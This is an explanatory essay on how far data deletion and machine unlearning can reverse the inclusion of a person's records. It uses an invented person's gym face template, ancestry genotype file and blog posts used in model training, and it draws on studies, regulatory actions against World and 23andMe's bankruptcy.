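# Irreversibility of data inclusion: what deletion and machine unlearning can promise

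## What would it mean to reverse the inclusion of a record?

A record is a stored item of data about a person, such as a photograph, a genotype file or a text. Data deletion removes records from the systems of an organisation that holds them. Machine unlearning, a branch of computer science, changes a trained AI model to remove the influence of chosen records, usually without retraining the whole model. Researchers began working seriously on machine unlearning in about 2016, largely with the right to erasure in European data protection law in mind. A single request may involve both deletion and unlearning, because by the time someone asks an organisation to delete a photograph, the organisation may have passed it to a partner or trained a model on it.

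Dorota Wilk, an invented person, joined a gym in 2019 that opens its doors by face recognition, and the gym kept her photograph. The same year she sent a saliva sample to an ancestry company, which gave her a list of relatives and kept her genotype file, a list of the DNA letters at several hundred thousand positions in her genome. She also blogged for six years on a free hosting site, partly about her bowel disease. In 2026 she asks all three to delete everything, and all three reply within the month that they have.

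By then the gym's software supplier has trained a face recognition model on members' photographs. The ancestry company has told a man in Leeds that Dorota is his half-sister, and has given genotype files to a drug company, whose researchers trained a model on them to predict disease risk. A developer of language models has copied her blog, along with much of the public web, and trained on it. A recruiter read one of her blog posts in 2023 and never called her back.

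"We have deleted your data" can mean at least four things, and an organisation can do any one of them without doing the others.

Reversing the inclusion of a record can mean erasing the stored record. The gym deletes the photograph, its backups, and the biometric template, which is the set of numbers its software computed from her face and stored for matching. Even this involves more than pressing delete. Murillo, Kramm and colleagues (2018), in *If I press delete, it's gone*, asked seven specialists at a large technology company what ordinary people ought to know about deletion. The specialists answered that deletion happens on servers beyond the screen and takes time, that backups exist, and that other people may hold shared copies. They added that a company often begins by cutting the link between the data and the person, and keeps the data a while longer. They also warned that information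 derived from deleted data can remain. For example, after someone deletes a song from a playlist, the profile of that person's musical taste still reflects it.

AI assistants have made erasure harder to judge. Many keep notes about each user in a separate store and look them up in later conversations. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, reports that every one of them still leaked personal details after its memory was completely deleted. ChatGPT's leakage rate was 26.7% in one test condition. In another, rates ranged from 2.2% for Microsoft's Copilot to 18.1% for the companion app Replika. The details ChatGPT still revealed included a visa approval and a history of ulcerative colitis.

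"Deleted" can also mean that the organisation will stop using the record. The blog host might keep the posts in a legal archive and promise to leave them there. The language model developer might put her blog on a list of sites to skip next time. Neither step erases anything. But a developer that erases the posts without also agreeing to stop using them can collect them again from a site that copied them. Output filters also fit best under this heading, because this software blocks certain outputs, and so stops one use of whatever the model contains, without changing the model itself. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls this suppression and insists on distinguishing it from removal, because the suppressed information may still be inside the model.

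Removing the record's influence on products already made is a third, separate task. Dorota's genotype file helped shape the drug company's risk model. Her influence on that model is the difference between it and the model that the same training would have produced without her file. Erasing the file does not remove that difference.

Finally, reversing the inclusion of a record would mean undoing its consequences. The man in Leeds knows he has a half-sister, and the recruiter hired someone else. People can repair some of this by reconsidering a decision or paying compensation, but no operation on a computer can make a reader forget. Bogen and colleagues likewise point out that unlearning gives some control over a model but none over what people do with its outputs.

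### How records become weights

Influence needs more explaining than the rest, because a model contains no file with Dorota's name on it.

A language model is a very long formula. Its input is a stretch of text, and its output is a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The numbers inside the formula are its weights. They start out random. During training, a program feeds in a passage, perhaps from one of Dorota's posts, and compares the model's probabilities with the word she actually wrote next. It then works out, for every weight, which small change would have made that word more probable, and nudges the weight that way. In practice it averages over a batch of passages by many different people before it moves anything:

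new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here B is the number of passages in the batch, g₁ is the slope of the error on the first passage (how fast the error grows as each weight increases), and η is a small number that keeps the step short. Training then moves on to the next batch. Face recognition and disease-risk models have different inputs and outputs, but developers commonly train them by the same kind of repeated adjustment.

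*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recent model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. No weight is shaped by one person's data alone. Dorota's record changed a typical weight slightly, and far less than everyone else's data did.

If the developer logged the adjustments Dorota's posts caused and subtracted them on request, the result would generally differ from a model trained without her, because later adjustments depend on where earlier ones left the model. A toy model with a single weight shows this. The weight starts at 0, and each record moves it halfway towards the record's own value. Dorota's value is 10, so the weight moves to 5. The next person's value is 4, so it moves to 4.5. Subtracting Dorota's logged step of 5 gives −0.5, but training without her would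 have given 2. Her influence on the finished model was therefore 2.5.

Anyone can redo the sum for one weight and two people, but with billions of weights and an enormous number of steps, the general way to get the right answer is to retrain from scratch, which means running the training again without Dorota's posts. This is why Bogen and colleagues say that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting data from a database. The training dataset does behave like a database, so a developer can find her posts there and take them out, but nobody can do that with the weights. In the unlearning literature, "removing" a record therefore normally means building a different model that never had it, or one close enough to that model by some formal definition. At the size of current models, retraining is often too expensive to do for one person's request.

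A model retrained without Dorota's data could still embarrass her. Suppose someone types in her age, her town and the medicines she takes, and asks what is wrong with her. A model trained on other patients' posts may well answer correctly. Bogen and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which a model reveals a health condition by combining what the user supplies with patterns from similar people. Dorota's data has no influence on the retrained model, yet the result may be no better for her.

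### When a model keeps a record

The typical record may be averaged with so many others that it has almost no influence of its own in practice. Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. If that rate holds for the model with 8 billion weights, its total capacity is about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 0.002 bits for each token of its training text, which is far too little to hold a copy of everything.

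But the space is not shared evenly, and some training records take up far more of it than others. A model has memorised a record when its weights store enough about it for some of it to be recoverable. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They slid a window along each book, gave the model 50 tokens at a time, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, counting anything above 0.1% as a success. This threshold is less lenient than it sounds, because a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the first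 few words were enough to extract nearly the whole book.

Researchers disagree about how much such outputs prove. Morris and colleagues object that a model can produce a text without having stored it, just as it can add two numbers whose sum it never saw in training. The best reply so far uses a control group. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the model OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from entries that appeared after its training ended. When prompted for an exact continuation of ten tokens, the model produced one for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later passages, which it could not have memorised. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one success behind the lower figure turned out to involve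 text that had been in the training data after all. Completing "Dorota Wilk suffers from" with the right disease is therefore only weak evidence that a model has memorised a text about her, whereas reproducing a paragraph of her blog word for word would be strong evidence of memorisation.

Failing to extract a text from a model proves much less. In the same work, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* passed the test for memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 12.3% of the book would reliably come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Most of what the model had stored was practically unreachable by that method. A developer who prompts a model for Dorota's posts and gets nothing back has therefore not shown that the posts are gone.

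Dorota's posts were probably not memorised if few people read them. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, could extract a larger share of more popular books, which they think have more copies in the training data. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models on facts about 200 individuals and found more memorisation in larger models and for people with a larger presence on the web. A viral post that other sites quoted is therefore more likely to have been memorised than one that forty people saw. It is also harder to delete, because Dorota does not control the copies that drive memorisation.

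Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a dataset or in a model's training data. Someone might use it to learn only whether a record was included, without recovering the record itself. *AttenMIA* (2026) explains that the test can work because models often behave differently on examples they were trained on than on examples they have not seen.

### What people expect from "delete"

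People who delete a record mostly expect it to be erased, so that nobody can look at it again. How complete they want the erasure to be depends on why they are deleting. Ramokapane, Such and Rashid (2022), in *What Users Want From Cloud Deletion and the Information They Need*, point out that a person tidying up an account may be content with a trash folder, while a person protecting their privacy may need the data completely gone.

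Few people have thought about a record's influence on a model. Murillo and colleagues interviewed 22 members of the German public in addition to specialists. Four of the 22 described deletion only in terms of what happens on the screen. Seven mentioned backups, and seven mentioned copies held by other people. Only one mentioned derived information, the item on the specialists' list closest to influence on a model.

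That was in 2018, and the interviews were about email and social media. Chatbots have since made people aware of model training, but only vaguely. Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) thought an assistant's notes about them were part of the model's training and therefore permanent. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. One thought the way to delete a conversation was to type "Delete" into it, but doubted this would work. People can want their data erased without expecting it to happen, and fifteen of the 18 believed the company would probably keep copies whatever they did.

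In the largest of these studies, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed 354 American chatbot users descriptions of privacy controls and asked how each would change their willingness to confide in a chatbot and their sense of protection. Deletion ranked at or near the top on both measures. Opting out of model training rated poorly, and its odds of a higher protection rating were a quarter of those for deleting a conversation. Many participants did not understand what training involved, and for some, the opt-out was the first indication that a company might train on their conversations.

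For anyone worried about models, ranking deletion above opting out is the wrong way round. Deleting a conversation after training does nothing to the weights, whereas an effective opt-out beforehand would have kept the conversation from influencing them. But the ranking makes sense if, as Kwesi and colleagues think, people see the delete button as "the ability to undo disclosure". That would mean reversing the consequences of disclosure, the one kind of reversal that no gym, ancestry company or blog host can deliver by deleting a file. A fair number of the participants suspected this. About a third doubted that the controls would work as promised, and one in six had concluded that nothing would protect them. One of the latter said that a Facebook account can be deleted, but "I can't make them delete their copy".

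## How far can a biometric record be deleted?

Dorota's request to the gym should be the easiest of her three to meet. A photograph and a template are ordinary files, and an organisation that can find every copy of a file can destroy them all. Most of the difficulty is in finding the copies, so it helps to trace the data from the camera to the places where it ends up.

### From camera to database

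When Dorota joined, a camera took her picture, and software located her face in it and computed the template, a list of numbers. Engineers design such software so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people do not. In Apple's Photos app the list has 128 numbers, according to Rijo's *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (2026). Fingerprint systems commonly store instead the position and direction of each point where a ridge ends or forks.

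The camera at the gym door takes a new picture. The software computes a second template from it and measures its distance from the stored one. The two are never identical, because the light has changed or she has had a haircut, so the door opens if the distance is below a threshold.

Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), has described in unusual detail a larger system of this kind, which belongs to World (formerly Worldcoin). World scans people's eyes, pays them in cryptocurrency and gives each of them one account as proof of being human. A device called the Orb checks that the user is a living person, photographs their irises and converts the pattern into an iris code, a string of zeros and ones. The Orb sends the code to World's servers, where software compares it with every code on file by counting the positions at which the two strings differ (the Hamming distance). A close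 enough match means that the person has registered before. Otherwise, World stores the new code and compares it with the codes of everyone who registers later.

The Orb normally deletes the pictures, but users could agree to let World keep images of their face and eyes, which would spare them a second visit if World changed its algorithm. Anyone who keeps a picture can compute the template again after deleting it, so the gym has to erase both the picture and the template.

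### Copies inside the organisation

By now Dorota's record is probably in several places. The gym's server makes a backup every night. The door may store its own list of templates so that it works when the network is down, and its log may include pictures from failed attempts, which help whoever has to fix the door. The software supplier has the photographs it trained on. These copies were made for ordinary reasons, but an employee who deletes her record in the membership system may not remove any of them.

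In 2025, thirty-two European data protection authorities asked controllers (organisations that decide why and how to use personal data) about the erasure requests they receive. They contacted 7,943 controllers, and 764 replied. The questions covered all kinds of personal data, not only biometrics. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", according to the *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit.

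The true level is probably lower. Four of the authorities that had contacted the most controllers got answers from between 0.6% and 14% of them, and the EDPB suggests that some of those that didn't answer had no procedure to describe or feared an investigation. Most of those that did answer had not received an erasure request in the previous two years. Some thought that closing a customer's account was the same as erasing the customer's data, and kept the data internally.

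Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for erasing one person from a backup. Some waited for the next backup to overwrite the old one, and many excluded backups from erasure by default without giving a reason. The EDPB accepts that this is a dilemma, because backups protect people's data against ransomware and editing them may be unwise. In that case the organisation should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. Otherwise, a gym that loads last month's backup after an attack could also restore Dorota's biometric record, and its door would open for her again. The gym therefore has to keep some record of whom it has erased, though a membership number should be enough.

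Many controllers anonymise data instead of deleting it, often to keep some of it for statistics. That can be lawful, but only if the remaining data no longer relates to anyone identifiable. Several authorities found controllers that had only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data, which does not count as deletion. Some large organisations used weaker methods than some mid-sized ones.

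This shortcut fails with biometric records because the template is itself an identifier, and a more durable one than a name, which a person can change. If the gym removes Dorota's name and address from her entry but keeps the template, anyone with the gym's software and a photograph of her can compute a new template, find the matching row and read the rest of it, such as when she came and went.

### Copies that have left

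In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. It first estimated that the stolen records included the fingerprints of about 1.1 million people. That September it raised the estimate to about 5.6 million, after officials found archived records with fingerprints that they had not yet analysed (Schumach (2015), in *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident*, gives both fingerprint figures). Because the agency did not have a full account of whose fingerprints it held, it would have had trouble erasing them on request.

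Erasing the originals after the theft would not have affected the stolen copies. Schumach said federal experts considered the ability to misuse fingerprints limited at the time, but that this could change as technology developed. The government offered the victims identity theft protection and set up a working group, with members from the FBI and the Defense Department, to consider future misuse. Fortune (2015) noted that people can't change their fingerprints as easily as their passwords.

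A password is arbitrary, so after a leak the user can choose a new one and the stolen one stops working. A fingerprint can't be replaced this way. The same finger unlocks the phone, identifies its owner at the border and will have to serve in systems not yet built, so a copy from 2015 may still be useful to a thief in 2045. Switching to another finger helps little, since background checks normally record all ten. The thief still has to get the copy past a sensor, and better sensors test for living skin, but that protection depends on every future system having a good sensor, which the victim can't control.

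Researchers also used to share copies openly by putting large collections of faces online, and some withdrew them after criticism. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced three such datasets through nearly 1,000 papers that cited them. Two had been withdrawn in 2019: Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which held about ten million pictures of some 100,000 people, and a Duke University dataset made from video of people on its campus. Researchers went on using both, partly through new datasets that other people had derived from them. Taking down a download page does not delete the copies people have already downloaded, and the people in the pictures generally had no way of knowing who had them.

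### Templates that can be cancelled

In 2001 Nalini Ratha, Jonathan Connell and Ruud Bolle of IBM proposed "cancelable biometrics", which would let an operator replace a stolen fingerprint record much as it would a stolen password. The system distorts a person's scan in a repeatable way before storing it, and distorts later scans in the same way before comparing them with the stored one. If someone steals the distorted template, the operator deletes it, picks a different distortion and enrols the person again.

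Websites protect stored passwords with a hash function, a one-way scramble whose output changes completely if the input changes by one character. This works because people type their passwords exactly. Hashing face scans the same way would lock every member out of the gym, because no two scans of a face are exactly alike. The distortion therefore has to keep similar scans similar and still be hard to undo. These aims conflict, because the more faithfully the distortion preserves the distances between faces, the more it reveals about them.

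Suppose, as a toy example, that a template has only four numbers, and that Dorota's are 5, 2, −4 and 1. The system computes three results, and stores a 1 for each positive result and a 0 for each negative one:

first − second = 3, second + third = −2, third − fourth = −5, so it stores 100.

Next week her scan comes out slightly differently, as 4.8, 2.3, −3.9 and 0.9. The results are 2.5, −1.6 and −4.8, which again give 100, and the door opens. After a theft, the operator switches to a different recipe:

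first + third = 1, second − fourth = 1, fourth − first = −4, so it stores 110.

The stolen code, 100, is now out of date. A thief who knows the old recipe can still learn from it that Dorota's first number is larger than her second, along with two similar facts, but many other faces fit all three. However, a real system has to store far more than three bits to tell its members apart, and each extra bit narrows the range of faces that fit. A thief who robs two systems that use different recipes can also combine the facts from both.

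*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO, 2022), better known as ISO/IEC 24745, sets out what a protected template should achieve. Its contents list includes irreversibility and unlinkability among the privacy requirements. A template is irreversible if nobody can work back from it to the face or finger, and templates are unlinkable if nobody who holds two databases can tell which entries belong to the same person. The standard also covers renewability, the operator's ability to revoke a template and issue a new one from the same finger.

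Ordinary face templates can be reversed. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018), Mai, Cao and colleagues trained a neural network to turn templates back into pictures, then tested whether a face recognition system would accept the pictures as the real person. They set the system to wrongly accept one stranger in a thousand. It accepted about 95% of the reconstructions when each was compared with the photograph used to make the template, and about 58% when each was compared with a different photograph of the same person. The 58% figure is more realistic for a break-in, and it is still very high. So an organisation that deletes a photograph but keeps an unprotected template has not really deleted the photograph.

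Cancelling a template helps only if it was already protected when it was stolen. It would do little for people whose fingerprint images were stolen, because someone who has the image can compute a template from it by any method they know.

### Facebook's templates and World's iris codes

Facebook's shutdown of face recognition shows how much can depend on exactly what a company deletes. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it was ending face recognition on its social network and would delete the templates of more than a billion people (Pesenti, 2021, *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*). It had built the templates from photographs in which users had tagged one another. Sherman told a US Senate committee that the company worked out what the tagged photographs of a person had in common and stored a summary (*Testimony of Rob Sherman*). In written answers, he added that friends could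 still tag a person by hand after Facebook had deleted that person's template.

The deletion was useful because it ended automatic recognition and left fewer templates for a thief to steal. But it did not require Facebook to remove the tagged photographs, which a company can use to compute new templates later. It also did not settle what should happen to the recognition model. US regulators have ordered some other companies to delete such models.

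Pesenti announced what Facebook would do, but the announcement did not verify the deletion. For an earlier, smaller deletion, Irish and German regulators reviewed source code and confirmed that Facebook had deleted its European face recognition data, according to Biometric Update's *Facebook mulls facial recognition for profile pictures*. Reviewing code is a good way to learn what a program does, but it is less reliable for finding out whether someone copied the data.

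World kept its iris codes as plain text in a database until May 2024, and BayLDA reprimanded it for this. The app's account deletion screen listed the iris code as something users could not delete. World was designed to allow each person only one account, and a person who could erase their code could register again.

World then told the authority that it had erased the codes. It had actually converted each code into two "shares". In a simplified version, suppose the code is 1011 and the first share is a random string, 0110. The second share has a 1 wherever the code and the random string differ, which gives 1101. Each share looks random on its own, but anyone who has both can compare them to recover 1011. World gave one share to its own German subsidiary and the other to a subsidiary of Tools for Humanity, the company that developed the Orb. Both used Amazon's cloud for the heavy computing.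 The subsidiaries could check newcomers against the database without combining the shares, and their contracts set a penalty for combining them.

World held that the shares were no longer personal data, so it had no duty to delete them. For five weeks that spring, it had let users erase their iris codes, but the option ended when the new system arrived.

Splitting the codes improves security, and it could have made deletion easier. If the shares are properly random, destroying one destroys the code, even if backups of the other exist. But World did not think it had to destroy either share. In December 2024 BayLDA ordered it to erase the shares from its European operation, along with any remaining iris codes, and to explain in writing how it had done so. World would have to pay €50,000 if it failed to erase the shares and another €50,000 if it failed to erase the codes. World appealed (Euronews,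 2024), and the deadlines start only when the decision becomes final.

In May 2025, Kenya's High Court gave World seven days to delete the data it had collected there, under the regulator's supervision (Mwanaspoti's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court order*). The regulator confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, more than eight months later, according to The Star's *Institute welcomes deletion of unlawful data by Worldcoin*. Kagonye (2026) quotes the regulator's notice in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*, but the quoted sentences do not explain how the regulator verified the deletion.

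Colombia's regulator ordered World to stop processing personal data in the country and to delete all its sensitive data, including the iris codes. Nearly two million people had registered there, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. The regulator also required a report from an outside body, within a month of the order's execution, certifying the deletion (Finance Colombia). The order became final in June 2026 (Moss, 2026, *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*). The regulator added that encrypting or splitting biometric data does not make it anonymous if the system can still single out an individual.

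Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has so far only issued a warning. Tools for Humanity told the AEPD in January 2026 that a newer version of the system anonymises the data once it leaves the Orb, and that users now keep their own biometric data. The AEPD replied in its *Advertencia* (2026) that the code might well still be biometric data, and doubted that people fully control data on their phones if they can access it only through the company's app. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* notes that the warning is not a finding that the company broke the law.

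The Colombian regulator seems to me to have the stronger argument about the splitting system. The database exists to detect whether an eye has been scanned before. If it can do that for Dorota, it holds information about her, however many pieces that information is split into. World can fairly reply that neither share-holder can recognise her alone, but they work together every time someone new registers. Rijo reports that a judge reasoned similarly about encryption in September 2026, in a suit against Apple under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and held that encrypted data in the cloud still counted as Apple's.

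### A deletion that works

Suppose Dorota had joined a more careful gym that had never shared her record or had a break-in. When she asks, it erases the photograph, the template and the door's own copy, and 30 days later it overwrites the last backup that includes her. The stored record is then completely deleted. She has to take the gym's word for it, but if the gym is honest, a thief who gets into the server next year will find nothing of hers, and a new owner cannot use her template in a way she never agreed to.

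But she is still as easy to recognise as before. Any camera that gets a clear view of her face can take a picture for a new template, and the same software will produce one very close to the template the gym destroyed.

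## Why are genetic records harder still to withdraw?

Dorota's ancestry company could delete her genotype file as thoroughly as a careful gym deletes a template, but it might still have her saliva, and its laboratory may have a legal duty to keep her results. Scientists may have published findings based partly on her data. Long stretches of her sequence are also in the files of her relatives, who have not requested deletion.

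One of the best-documented cases is 23andMe, which sells genetic tests that use saliva samples sent by post. After it went bankrupt in 2025, members of Congress publicly questioned its managers about what happens when a customer asks it to delete their data.

### The saliva and the file

23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki explained the company's test at a June 2025 hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (*Securing Americans' Genetic Information*, 2025). A customer's saliva goes to Labcorp, a laboratory company, which reads about 600,000 positions in the genome where people are known to differ. Labcorp sends the results to 23andMe as a data file. The customer decides whether to have the leftover saliva stored or thrown away.

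The file covers about one in 5,000 letters of the genome, while the saliva contains all of them. Wojcicki said that 23andMe had occasionally run whole-genome analysis for research. So a company that deletes the file but keeps the saliva can make a new, much larger file.

A company may also hold DNA letters that it inferred rather than read from a person's sample. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a model can often infer missing letters from the ones nearby. Jackson (2026), in *Your DNA Kit Feeds a Surveillance Database*, compares this to autocomplete and puts the additions at millions of data points. A full deletion has to include these inferred letters and any disease risks the company has computed from them.

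Two days before the bankruptcy, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Urgently Issues Consumer Alert for 23andMe Customers* (2025) gave separate instructions for deleting the data, destroying the sample and withdrawing consent to research. Deleting the whole account does all three, under 23andMe's *Full Privacy Statement*, updated in May 2026. But a customer who only opts out of research leaves both the file and any stored saliva with the company. So does one who clicks "Permanently Delete Data" but overlooks the follow-up email needed to confirm the request, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *23andMe Bankruptcy*.

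### What the laboratory has to keep

Joseph Selsavage, then interim chief executive, told the House committee that 23andMe erased all of a departing customer's digital data except their name, email address and purchase information. However, 23andMe's *Privacy Statement* (2023) said that the company "and/or" its laboratory would keep customers' genetic information, date of birth and sex, as the law required, even after they deleted their accounts. Both can be true if Selsavage meant only 23andMe's own systems and the laboratory kept the results. But anyone who heard only his answer would reasonably have concluded that no copy of the genotype remained.

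Federal rules, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), require laboratories to keep patients' test records and reports for at least two years. California requires three years from the date of the test, according to the version of the law in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021).

Such rules exist for good reasons. *Statement of Joseph Selsavage* (2025), written testimony to a Senate committee, describes a customer who had a double mastectomy after her 23andMe report led her to consult doctors. If a patient like her later doubts the result, someone has to be able to show what the laboratory measured.

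But the retention periods are short. A laboratory that tested Dorota in 2019 under both rules could have destroyed her results in 2022, unless a longer rule also applied. Both rules set only a minimum, so neither requires the laboratory to destroy the results. Neither rule mentions genotype files, so it is unclear how much of a file with hundreds of thousands of letters a laboratory must keep. 23andMe also cited the accreditation requirements of the College of American Pathologists, and did not give its customers a date by which the last copy would be gone.

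### Studies that are already finished

Selsavage testified that over 80% of 23andMe's customers had agreed to take part in research and that the company had published 293 papers since 2010. In its 2023 statement, 23andMe warned customers that research already performed or published would not be "reversed, undone, or withdrawn" if they changed their minds.

At the House hearing, Representative Gary Palmer asked about customers who opted out after 23andMe had begun working with the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Wojcicki replied that 23andMe removed their data from all future analyses. When Palmer pressed her about the past, she said that what GlaxoSmithKline had received was "the aggregate", such as the finding that a specific gene is associated with Parkinson's disease.

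Leaving finished studies alone is mostly reasonable. One person among 100,000 rarely changes a finding, and other scientists can't check a paper if its data keep changing. Dorota has a stronger complaint, because her ancestry company gave the drug company individual genotype files. The drug company could delete its copy of her file without changing any published result.

Wojcicki's answer also assumes that a summary reveals nothing about the individuals in it. Geneticists widely believed this until 2008, and put such summaries online. Homer and colleagues disproved it in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008).

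Everyone has two copies of nearly every position in the genome. If Dorota has the letter A on both copies at some position, her frequency of A there is 1. If she has it on one copy, her frequency is 0.5, and otherwise it is 0. A study typically publishes the average of these frequencies over all its participants. The test asks whether Dorota is closer to the study's average than to the general population's:

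score = |Dorota − population| − |Dorota − study|

Here are invented figures for four positions and a study of ten people:

| Position | Dorota | Population | Study | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |

The average score is +0.025, which is weak evidence that she was in the study. With only four positions, this could easily be chance, and position 3 is evidence against it.

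Combining many positions can make Dorota's presence in a study detectable. In a study of 1,000 people, she moves each average only a thousandth of the way towards her own letters. Chance differences between the participants and the population are about 30 times larger, so no single position reveals her presence. But chance raises the score at some positions and lowers it at others, while her presence always raises it. Averaging the score over 100,000 independent positions shrinks the effect of chance by a factor of about 316 (the square root of 100,000) without shrinking hers, which is then about ten times larger.

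Homer and colleagues developed their method for crime scenes, where many people may have left DNA on the same object. They tested it on mixtures of real people's DNA and could detect a person who had contributed less than 0.1% of the mixture. They pointed out that the same arithmetic works on the published averages of medical studies, which makes their method an early form of membership inference.

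An attacker must already have Dorota's genotype, and learns only that she took part in the study. That can still hurt her, because if everyone in the study had bowel disease, the attacker learns that she has it too.

Within days, in August 2008, the US National Institutes of Health took summary data from such studies off its public websites and made researchers apply for access. *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun et al., 2009) then found that the test produced many more false alarms in practice than its inventors had believed, partly because it depends on comparing the study with a population of the right ancestry. In November 2018 the NIH reopened most of the summaries to the public, except those from studies that institutions had marked as sensitive.

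Publishing new averages without Dorota could make things worse for her, because comparing them with the old ones could reveal her genotype. At position 1 in the table, the ten participants had 11 copies of the letter A out of 20, or 0.55. Without Dorota, the other nine have 9 out of 18, or 0.50. Anyone who had kept the old table and knew that one person had left could subtract 9 from 11 and learn that both of her copies are A. They could do the same at every position where the published figures were precise enough.

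### Relatives keep their own copies

Dorota and the man in Leeds share one parent. At about half the positions in his file, one of his two letters is a copy of one of hers. Deleting her file doesn't change his, and he has every right to keep it.

A person's genetic record can reveal useful information about relatives. Selsavage's Senate testimony describes a customer called Andrew, whose test showed that he carried a variant linked to blood clots. When his father collapsed with clots in his heart, Andrew told the doctors about the variant, and they confirmed that his father had it too. An insurer or a thief with Andrew's record could also infer that his father might carry the variant.

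The 2023 breach at 23andMe showed how far damage can spread through connections between relatives. According to Selsavage, the attacker got into about 14,000 accounts by trying usernames and passwords stolen from other websites. Many customers had switched on DNA Relatives, a feature that shows some profile information to genetic matches. This let the attacker see information about more than 6 million people, however strong their own passwords were. iTnews' *California sues 23andMe over large 2023 data breach* reports accusations that the attacker appeared to have targeted customers with Chinese and Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry and had offered their information for sale.

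Relatives' records can also identify someone who has never taken a test. In April 2018 Californian police arrested Joseph DeAngelo, known as the Golden State Killer, after finding distant relatives of his on a public genealogy site. Erlich and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, estimated how often such searches could succeed. Erlich was then chief science officer of the genealogy company MyHeritage. The team treated people in a database of 1.28 million consumer test-takers as unknown and searched for their relatives among the rest. About 60% of searches for people of European descent found a third cousin or closer relative, and about 15% found a second cousin or closer.

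A third cousin is only a starting point, because people have hundreds of relatives at about that distance. The searcher has to find the ancestors that the cousin and the unknown person might share, usually great-great-grandparents, and then trace their descendants through public records. Erlich and colleagues estimated that this would give a list of about 850 people. Knowing where the person lived to within 100 miles removed 57% of them. Knowing their age to within five years removed 91% of the rest, and knowing their sex halved what was left, to about 16 or 17 names. The company 23andMe told customers that it or its laboratory might keep some details after deletion, including age and sex.

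The team also estimated that a database covering just 2% of a population would contain a third cousin of almost everyone in it. This makes individual deletion a weak defence. Suppose a database covers 4% of a population and 15% of its members delete their files. The database would still cover 3.4% of the population, so the people who left would remain about as easy to trace as before.

These figures apply to people of European descent, who were heavily overrepresented in such databases. Someone still has to do the genealogy, and the site must permit the search. 23andMe stated in 2023 that it would not give information to the police without a valid court order, subpoena or search warrant. This policy only restricts how the data is used, and a new owner or a new law could change it.

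### When the company is sold

23andMe filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025. Its privacy statement allowed it to sell customers' personal information in a bankruptcy, provided that the same statement applied under the new owner.

About 1.9 million customers asked for deletion in the eleven weeks between the bankruptcy filing and the House hearing on 10 June. Selsavage called this "roughly 15 percent", which fits the 13 million customers in his written testimony better than the 15 million that others at the hearing cited. About 85% of customers had not asked, and some of them had probably never heard about the bankruptcy or had forgotten taking the test.

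On 27 June the court approved a sale to TTAM, a nonprofit that Wojcicki had created. The price was $305 million, according to the Utah Attorney General, and TTAM agreed to let customers delete their data at any time, with new ways for state regulators to check that it honoured their requests. California opposed the sale, arguing that customers had a right to consent before anyone transferred their genetic data. Alaska's terms were stricter. Must Read Alaska's *Alaska secures privacy protections for 23andMe users in bankruptcy settlement* reports that TTAM would receive Alaskans' data only if they had opted in or later gave explicit consent. The terms also provided for automatic deletion after 12 months in some cases. An Alaskan customer who did nothing could therefore have their file deleted, whereas elsewhere the file went to the new owner.

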